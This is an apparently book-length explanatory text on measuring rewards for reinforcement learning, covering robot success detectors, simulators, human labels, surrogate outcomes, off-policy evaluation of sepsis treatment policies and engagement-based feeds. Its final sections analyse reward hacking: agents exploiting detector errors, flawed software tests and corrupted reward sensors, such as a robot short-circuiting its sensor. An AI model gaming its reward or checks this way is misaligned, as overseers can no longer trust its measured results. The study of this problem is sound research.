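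Simpler instruments also have problems. A scale under the glass often lags by one or two seconds and cannot show where the water is. Force sensors in the arm can measure how much water has left the jug, but only if they are more precise than the ones on the robot in this study.

Schenck and Fox's robot used the volume estimate to control the pour, tilting the cup more slowly as the estimate neared the target. The same estimate could serve as a reward, for example minus the difference between the target and the estimated volume. This reward would leave out spills, because the estimate uses only pixels that show the inside of the container. The thermal camera was expensive, so Schenck and Fox used its readings to train neural networks that estimate volume from colour video alone. Over 30 pours with those networks, the final amount was off by 38 ml on average, which would be 19% of a 200 ml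 glass. That figure includes errors in both estimating the volume and controlling the cup. Schenck and Fox did not expect the network that finds water in the image to work in other settings or on other tasks.

For a door, the usual solution is a sensor on the door itself. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review experiments from their own groups in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an inertial measurement unit, the kind of motion sensor found in phones, measured the angles of the door and its handle. The door's angle is a convenient reward because it rises steadily as the door opens, so a half-open door can earn partial credit. But it doesn't show whether the robot has scratched the door or bent the handle.

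*Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) compared a reward learned from images with a baseline whose ground-truth reward came from this kind of sensor on a door. The baseline's controller also took the sensor reading as an input, so a robot trained that way would need a sensor on every door it opened, even after it had finished learning.

A robot can use the sensors in its own body from one door to the next. *DoorBot* (2025) describes a robot that detects a missed grasp from low resistance in its gripper, and finds out whether to push or pull by moving back slightly and measuring the force. The robot can use these readings to tell whether its hand is holding something, but they don't directly show whether the door is open wide enough to walk through.

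Researchers have used motion capture to track objects that a robotic hand has to turn or move, and Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier example. Cameras around the room follow markers attached to the object. Once software has the object's position and orientation, the reward can be the negative of its distance from the target pose. But fingers can cover the markers, each new object needs its own markers, and the method works only in the area the cameras surround. Ibarz and colleagues describe motion capture for a four-legged robot that was learning to walk. A legged robot has trouble measuring precisely how far its body has moved, so even a reward for walking fast depended on equipment in the room.

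A simpler check made it possible to train robots to grasp at a much larger scale. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms made about 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each step. To check this, the arm moved out of view and the camera took a picture of the bin. The gripper then opened over the bin, and the camera took a second picture. The two pictures would match if the gripper had been empty, so the software subtracted one from the other and recorded a success when the difference was large enough. Ibarz and colleagues report that the system also used the position of the gripper's fingers, which can show whether they have closed on something.

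Dropping the object also put it back in the bin for the next attempt, so the robots could run unattended at night and on weekends.

The check made some mistakes. In the final test, each of the seven robots made 102 attempts, and the best policy succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers reviewed 28 recorded failures and found that three were actually successes. They note that the check can miss small objects, and they reasonably conclude that a policy can learn well despite a little noise in its reward. But reviewing failures can't reveal false positives, which are failed grasps recorded as successes. In principle, an object rolling across the bin between the two pictures could cause one.

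The result also depended on when the system checked. The robot sometimes lifted a toy octopus by one leg and ended the attempt because the grasp looked good, but the toy then slipped out as the arm kept rising. The system counted this as a failure, but would have counted it as a success if it had checked earlier.

Comparing two pictures works for grasping because any object will do and dropping it does no harm. The comparison wouldn't show whether the robot had picked the object someone asked for. If the task were to set a cup upright on a shelf, dropping the cup would destroy the result the robot was supposed to check. Singh and colleagues consider the need to build new instruments for every new task a major obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning in robotics.

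### Perception comes back through the reward

Robots traditionally ran separate programs in sequence to find the objects in an image, work out their positions and plan the movement. End-to-end learning replaces these programs with a single neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to program the robot to recognise a cup or a shelf.

But to compute the reward, someone usually has to put a sensor on the cup or build the cup detector that end-to-end learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Singh et al. and Ibarz et al. both point out this circularity, and Ibarz et al. say it partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

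A policy may need extra instruments only while it is learning. In one experiment that Ibarz and colleagues review, a robot learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube. During training, the robot held the cube in its other hand, which gave the learning algorithm the cube's exact position. The finished policy used only camera images. Similarly, Schenck and Fox no longer needed their thermal camera once their networks could work from colour video.

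It again becomes difficult to tell whether a robot has succeeded when it has to learn something new in a place without instruments, such as a customer's kitchen. Singh and colleagues note that a hand-built detector also doesn't improve with practice. If it consistently classifies a cup at the edge of the shelf as safely in place, more training will only make the robot better at leaving cups there.

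### Resets and final tests need measuring too

Resetting a task between attempts usually requires finding the objects first. According to Ibarz and colleagues, in most robot learning experiments one person has watched one robot, resetting the scene and stopping the robot when it did something unsafe. Some laboratories have built equipment to do part of this work, such as bins with tilted edges that keep objects from falling out. Zhu and colleagues mention a second robot that picked up dropped balls.

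Leaving out resets can also make the training results misleading. When Zhu and colleagues trained their simulated hand without resets, the object stayed close to the target, so the policy looked good. A separate test, with its own starting positions and measurements, showed that the policy did very badly from other positions, probably because the hand had mostly practiced with the object already at the target.

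Such tests take time on a real robot. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), the baseline evaluation consisted of 50 physical trials of up to 60 seconds each, with the objects and containers in varied positions. The robot succeeded in 28, or 56%. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. Reliably detecting an improvement from 56% to 65% would take several hundred trials of each policy.

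The robot may also change during testing. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on a gripper's fingers lowered one grasping policy's performance by 5% within 800 grasps. If researchers test the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the difference in results may come from the wear.

### A simpler reward still needs a detector

A designer can avoid most of the problems with weights and shaping bonuses by writing a reward that depends only on reaching the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest version, the minimum-time task, in which the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal.

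If the agent runs out of time, the robot moves to a new starting position and the same episode continues, with the reset time added to the total. Suppose the time limit is 100 steps and a reset takes 20 steps. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −(3 × 120 + 25) = −385.

The researchers compared this reward with two common alternatives, using a simulated two-joint arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target. The target was large in one version of the task and small in the other.

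| Reward | At each step | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped |

Thirty agents were trained with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings. The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, while those with the minimum-time reward learned slowly and unevenly. After training, however, the minimum-time agents reached the large target about three times as fast and the small one about twice as fast. They also stayed on the target longer. On the small target, they scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

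The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only the minimum-time task required the arm to nearly stop, which probably helped those agents stay on the target regardless of the reward's effect. Minimum-time learning also works only if an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues suggest at least 10 times in 20,000 steps as a rule of thumb. A robot will touch a nearby target that often by moving at random, but it won't make a bed that way.

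Four real robots then learned from camera images, all within a few hours of robot time. They all received a reward of −1 per step, but each needed its own test for whether it had reached the goal.

| Robot | Goal | The episode ended when |
|---|---|---|
| Create, a wheeled robot | Reach a green sticky note | The note filled at least 20% of the image |
| UR5, an arm | Bring the fingertip to a red blob on a screen | The blob filled more than 1.5% of the image |
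| Vector, a low-cost wheeled robot | Reach its charger | The charger's symbol was centred and filled about 25% of the image |
| Franka, an arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | The bag filled more than 12% of the image |

These tests estimate distance from the target's size in the image. An object of width w at distance d fills a share of the image roughly proportional to (w/d)². A bean bag twice as wide would reach the 12% threshold from twice as far away, and the robot would stop too early. A test based on colour could also fail if a similarly coloured object came into view. Vasan and colleagues chose tasks in which the target looks bigger as the robot gets closer, but many other goals, such as locking a door, have no such visual sign.

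For the two arms, the researchers also trained policies with a guiding reward. They calculated it from the target's coloured pixels, giving more weight to those near the centre of the image. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster than these and stayed on the target longer. The minimum-time reward didn't need the pixel weights or a scaling factor, but the robot still had to detect the coloured target.

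*π\*0.6* (2025), which describes a system for improving robot policies through practice, uses a similar reward. The reward is −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The paper presents this as suitable for essentially any task. The formula can be that general because everything specific to the task goes into a separate label, which records whether the attempt succeeded.

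### Taking the reward from a simulator

Detecting success is easier in simulation, where the reward can be based on the true state of the simulated world. In a simulated task in *The Power of the Senses* (2023), the robot receives a reward of 300 when a door opens, without needing a sensor in the handle. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a collection of simulated tasks that test a robot's memory, determines success directly from conditions such as whether the robot has reached a goal region or completed a sequence in the right order.

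Researchers can then copy the trained policy to a real robot. The policy has to work from the real robot's sensors, but the reward can use any information in the simulator, because a policy doesn't need a reward to choose its actions.

Many of the most mature uses of reinforcement learning in robotics use this approach. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published work from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, used in commercial products. They found that work at levels 3 and 4, tested under real operating conditions, often used policies trained in simulation and transferred without further training. They also found that dense rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback, were effective.

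The approach worked especially well for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly easy to simulate. It also worked for manipulation tasks where people could design a dense reward in advance, such as grasping and assembly. It did less well on more varied tasks, such as picking up and placing different objects. Tang and colleagues describe these patterns in their overview without giving counts. They caution that their grades are partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

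Once a robot leaves the simulator, it can no longer compute the reward it trained on. For example, a walking robot rewarded for its exact speed in simulation can't measure that speed exactly outdoors, so it can't use the same reward to keep learning. Robots need to keep learning because their hardware wears out. In extreme cases, Ibarz and colleagues saw walking policies stop working after only a few weeks because the hardware had changed.

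Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy that was trained only in simulation and succeeded 70% of the time on a real robot. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, its success rate rose to 91%. The simulator could not determine whether those grasps had succeeded, so the extra training needed another way to check them.

Newer work replaces the hand-built simulator with a model that generates video of what would happen. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains policies this way in roughly 25 to 35 hours per task and avoids the manual resets and constant supervision of training on a physical robot. But unlike an ordinary simulator, generated video has no built-in record of where each object is, so deciding whether the robot succeeded again requires interpreting images.

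### Asking a person to label each attempt

A person can watch the robot and record whether each attempt succeeded, which saves researchers from building a detector. HIL-SERL, a recent system for training real robots with human help, can take its reward from a person pressing a key. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used HIL-SERL to train a Franka arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack cubes, for 30,000 steps per task.

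The time it takes to label a robot's attempts by hand depends mainly on how many there are. In 2019, Singh and colleagues considered labelling every attempt impractical because the algorithms of the time needed so many. Labelling Kalashnikov and colleagues' 580,000 grasps at five seconds each would take about 806 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

Some recent systems need far fewer attempts because they start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success rates on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. A learned model supplied the rewards. If a person had labelled the attempts instead, and each one took a minute, they would have had to watch for about 3 hours and 20 minutes per task, not counting resets. A laboratory could easily do that for one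 task, but a hundred tasks would take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

Nearly all of that time would go into watching the robot, since pressing the key takes only a moment, so automating the label doesn't necessarily free the person from watching. In the experiments with the Franka arm, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, replaced the key press and greatly reduced the labelling work. People still stepped in to guide the arm, though less often as training went on.

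Tang and colleagues report growing interest in methods that don't rely on simulation or shaped rewards, and find that human demonstrations help with real-world learning, especially in manipulation. HIL-SERL and the system in *π\*0.6* both fit this trend and can learn from a simple judgement of success or failure. Two systems are too few to show how common human labelling has become.

People can also misjudge the result. Schenck and Fox published photographs of their containers with water levels 50 ml apart and noted that even a person would find the difference hard to see. Someone judging whether a robot has poured 200 ml could easily press the success key when it has poured only 160 ml. A scale under the glass would measure the amount more accurately, but the task would again need a special instrument.

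## What if the outcome comes late, goes unrecorded or is disputed?

Even perfect sensors would leave some outcomes late, unobserved or disputed. A school can't wait twenty years to find out whether smaller classes raised its pupils' earnings. A hospital knows whether a patient survived, but not whether that patient would have survived a different treatment. Readers of a news feed may disagree about what makes a feed good.

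### Results that arrive too late

Online platforms test changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about these tests. The experts agreed that platforms care most about long-term results, usually over a quarter or a year, but typical tests last between three days and three months. Platforms often have to predict from a week of clicks, likes and return visits whether a new ranking algorithm will increase the number of daily users in six months.

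A surrogate outcome is a short-term measurement that stands in for a later result. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. An agent can receive a reward based on a surrogate within days, but it will learn the wrong behaviour if the surrogate improves and the later result doesn't.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the conditions under which the substitution works. Let W be the treatment, S the short-term measurements, Y the long-term result and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The central condition, which Prentice proposed in 1989, is

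P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

The condition means that once we know a person's background and short-term measurements, knowing whether they received the treatment doesn't help us predict the long-term result. It fails if the treatment also affects that result in ways the measurements don't capture. For instance, smaller classes may raise earnings by improving social skills, which a maths test doesn't measure.

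Two other conditions are needed. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records from which researchers learn it. From those records, they estimate the surrogate index, which is the expected long-term result for someone with a given background and given short-term measurements:

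index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

If all three conditions hold, the difference in the average index between the two groups equals the treatment's average effect on the long-term result.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate how a surrogate can mislead. As a made-up example, suppose a shop's past advertisements described its products accurately. Of the people who clicked on them, 10% bought something, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The shop now tests a clickbait advertisement that attracts many people with no interest in the product, so only 3% of those who click buy anything.

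| Per 1,000 people | Accurate advertisement | Clickbait advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 400 |
| Sales predicted from clicks | 200 × 10% + 800 × 1% = 28 | 400 × 10% + 600 × 1% = 46 |
| Actual sales | 28 | 400 × 3% + 600 × 1% = 18 |

The surrogate predicts 18 more sales, but the shop makes 10 fewer. Prentice's condition fails because the chance that a click leads to a sale depends on which advertisement the person saw.

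A second surrogate can help. Suppose the old records also show that 18% of clickers who stayed on the website for a minute bought something, compared with 2% of those who left sooner. If only 25 of the 400 clickbait visitors stay that long, the new prediction is 25 × 18% + 375 × 2% + 600 × 1% = 18, which is correct. But an advertisement that led to an entertaining video could keep visitors on the site without selling them anything, and the prediction would be wrong again.

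Researchers can't check Prentice's condition when one data set lacks the long-term result and the other lacks the treatment. Athey and colleagues therefore tested their method on a job-training programme whose long-term effect was already known. In Riverside, California, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict this effect from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used records of 13,725 people in three other places to build the index.

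| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed the early gains would last would have overestimated it. The index's estimate was far too low after one quarter but close after six. The early data alone could not have shown that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked in past studies, which would help with similar programmes in future.

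The choice of surrogate also affects what a learned policy achieves. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue detectably beat the status quo, while policies trained on one to six months of revenue did not.

Old records can mislead even when the short-term measurements capture every route by which the treatment works. People with plenty of free time tend to use an app heavily this week and still be using it in six months, so the records exaggerate how much heavy use now causes long-term use. A notification may persuade someone to open the app more often, but it doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this kind of hidden factor can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term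 retention falls.

The experts in the workshop thought such reversals were rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also list exceptions, several involving content quality. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

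Few long tests exist, and platforms usually end a test early if the results look very bad, so there is little evidence about how well surrogates work for harmful changes. A surrogate can also stop working once people try to increase it. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days.

### Treatments nobody gave

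Nobody can observe the outcome of an action that was never taken. Platforms can test each version of a product on thousands of random users. Hospitals can't experiment so freely with patients, so researchers who apply reinforcement learning to medicine usually start with records of past treatment.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. They have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) reports growing doubt about a single target and continuing debate about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

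The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends doses of both treatments. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and in each block it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses.

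The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether the patient survived. A reward for reaching the blood-pressure target would have given frequent feedback, but blood pressure is only a surrogate for survival. A 2026 review, *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, found that starting vasopressors early brought patients to the target sooner but did not improve survival in two large randomised trials.

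Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how well records can support this kind of policy. The group included two of the AI Clinician's developers and trained its own policies on data from 19,275 patients. The reward was zero until the end of a patient's record, then 100 for survival or −100 for death. Most people would accept survival as a goal, though this reward ignores later quality of life. The larger problem is that the records show each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received.

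Estimating how well a new policy would have done from records of an old one is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy chooses treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) the probability that the doctors chose it. Each patient's weight is

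w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

with one factor for each decision. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all patients, of weight times return.

Suppose a new policy always gives a low dose, while doctors gave a low dose half the time. After two decisions, a patient who received a low dose both times has a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 4, and all other patients have a weight of zero. About a quarter of patients count, and each counts four times, so the estimate is correct on average. But fewer patients match the policy over longer stays. The average stay in these records is 13 decisions, and if doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would match it at all 13.

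Gottesman and colleagues' test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

With so few matches, the estimates could favour absurd policies. By one method, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, even better than the doctors' own decisions. The patients who had received neither treatment were less ill to begin with, so more of them survived.

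Gottesman and colleagues also used a learned model of how patients respond to treatment. Its estimates varied less but were far too high. Because the researchers discounted rewards by 5% per block, survival after 13 blocks was worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51. With the actual death rate of 21%, the doctors' policy was worth about 0.51 × (79 − 21) ≈ 30. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that value, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to fall by more than half.

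Other researchers had used a simpler check, plotting death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two doses agreed, which seemed to support the policy. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and are the most likely to die, so the curves mostly reflected how ill the patients were.

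They advise researchers to evaluate policies close to what doctors already do, check how many patients contribute to each estimate, and ask clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added data and checks, but they still rely mostly on past records. The OVISS study (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) trained a policy for deciding when to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. Using data from more than 14,000 patients, it projected that the odds of dying would be 19% lower under the policy than under the doctors' decisions (odds ratio 0.81).

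Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, credit OVISS with testing its policy on three independent data sets but question its reward, which subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 when the dose of norepinephrine, the first-line drug, went down. Without discounting, twenty reductions would cancel out a death, much as a few seconds of fast driving could cancel out a crash in the earlier driving reward. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with the smaller rewards kept below the penalty for death.

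The records also lacked important information, such as whether doctors had successfully treated the source of the infection. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole projected benefit if it were associated with both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a combined relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so they don't establish a benefit. But those trials didn't test the timing that OVISS recommends, and better timing might still help.

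*Smart Imitator* (2025) reports an even larger improvement, with an estimated death rate of 11.87% for its best sepsis policy and 21.36% for the doctors. But the effective sample size, a measure of how much data supports an estimate, was 860 for the policy and 37,915 for the doctors. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for giving steroids on one database and tested it on another. A second database can show whether a policy generalises to other hospitals, but it still lacks the outcomes of treatments its patients didn't receive.

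A randomised trial can compare the average results of two treatments, but it can't show how any one patient would have done on the other treatment. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes such a comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial should help settle when to start vasopressin, but it compares two fixed thresholds and doesn't test a learned policy.

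### What people click and what they say they want

People disagree about what makes a good social media feed, even though the platform can record almost everything users do there. Most feeds rely on engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, replying or watching a video. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences", and these can differ from the "stated preferences" people report when asked.

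In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of tweets in an experiment with 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users also rated the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions, and answered further questions about political tweets.

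The table compares the engagement feed with the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |
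| Author expresses anger: all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger: political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| User feels angry | +0.27 |
| User feels happy | +0.12 |
| User's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking. Users slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but valued the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Even with better tracking, the platform would have to choose which of these measures to use as its goal.

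Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. From each user's roughly 20 tweets, they kept the ten highest-scoring, breaking ties at random. Users were bound to rate these tweets highly because the researchers had selected them for their ratings, so it is more informative that the tweets were also less angry and partisan than those in the engagement feed and made users happier.

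The survey-based feed contained less political hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The survey-based feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents, so it could reinforce users' existing beliefs. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the tweets affected users' opinions of either political side.

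When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users' exposure to their own side did not increase. This rule does more than measure what users want, because someone has to decide that reducing hostility is a goal. A platform that also wants to keep some engagement in its reward must again choose weights.

The experiment does not show how a survey-based feed would work at full scale. Half the tweets came from the engagement algorithm, and a platform could choose from many more tweets, perhaps including more civil posts from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms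 on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

Survey answers can correct a reward that counts attention as approval, but platforms collect few of them. To use them as a reward for every post, a platform would need a model to predict the missing answers, and its predictions could be wrong. A survey of readers also leaves out the people a post attacks. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so after a year with a feed, their survey answers may partly reflect what it has shown them.

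## What happens when an agent optimises a faulty measurement?

Suppose a robot is learning to set a cup upright on a shelf. After each attempt, a camera-based detector gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It catches 95% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its average measured reward is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

A policy with a true success rate of 0.60 has a measured rate of 0.59, and one with a true rate of 0.70 has a measured rate of 0.68. The detector shrinks the difference between them from 0.10 to 0.09, but the better policy still scores higher. The measured rate, 0.05 + 0.9p, always rises with the true rate p, so errors that are equally likely on every attempt never reverse the order of two policies. They only slow learning. Telling these two policies apart takes about a quarter more attempts than with a perfect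 detector.

The same errors do more damage when success is rare. Early in training, perhaps only 1% of attempts succeed:

| | Attempts | Reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 95 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 reported successes, or 16%, are real, so a learning method that copied every reported success would mostly copy failures. An attempt that succeeds is still 19 times as likely to earn the reward as one that fails, so a method that averages over many attempts will still improve the policy, but slowly. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time takes about five times as many attempts as it would with a perfect detector.

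Suppose that when the cup lies on its side behind a box, with only the rim showing, the detector wrongly counts it as a success 90% of the time. A policy that always leaves the cup there never succeeds, but its measured success rate is 90%. A policy that makes ordinary attempts would have to succeed more than 94% of the time to score higher. Training that maximises measured reward would therefore replace a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with one that always leaves the cup behind the box.

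Testing the detector beforehand could easily miss this error. If one in every thousand failures in the test set ended with the cup behind the box, the overall false positive rate would rise from 5% to only about 5.1%. After training, nearly every attempt might end that way. The detector's average accuracy describes the mix of attempts in its test set, and training changes that mix. A much cruder detector that accepted 80% of successes and 20% of failures in every scene would still rank every policy correctly. The most important factor is whether the agent can find an error and repeat it, as agents have done with learned success classifiers and flawed software tests.

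### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is impossible. They compare the true reward with a proxy, which is the reward the agent actually optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

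Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. If no two policies allow this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and an agent can keep improving on the proxy without doing worse on the true reward. The cup detector with uniform errors is unhackable, but the one with the bad scene is not.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Each reward lists the value of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

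| True reward | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

Leaving a room out of the proxy is sometimes harmless, but not always. A proxy that ignores small differences can become hackable when one room matters a little more.

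Even the harmless cases are harmless only if the robot makes fixed choices. If the robot in the first row can toss a coin to decide what to clean, the worse policy can score higher on the proxy. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the bedroom when the coin lands heads, averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the agent can adjust those frequencies by tiny amounts in many directions. In all other cases, some adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only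 policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomise. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. But the proof shows only that such a proxy exists. A designer who can't write down the true reward has no direct way to check whether their own proxy qualifies.

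The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that don't depend on history. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small, even if training would never produce the policies involved. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that policy. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

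In some published training runs, the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a proxy will remain safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. If the cup robot's base policy succeeds 60% of the time, a policy that always hides the cup behind the box counts as hacking. A policy that succeeded 65% of the time and hid the cup on its other attempts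 would not count, because it would still improve on the base policy. But its measured score would greatly exaggerate the improvement, so someone relying on that score could still make a bad decision about using the robot.

### Can an agent work out which readings are wrong?

An agent that knew about the bad scene could simply ignore the rewards it received there. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied when an agent could learn this for itself. They add a corruption function C to the usual Markov decision process. In a state s with true reward r, the agent receives

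r̂ = C_s(r)

Random noise in the reward averages out if the agent visits a state often enough, but corruption doesn't, because the same state can give the same wrong reading every time. In one paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward whatever the robot is doing.

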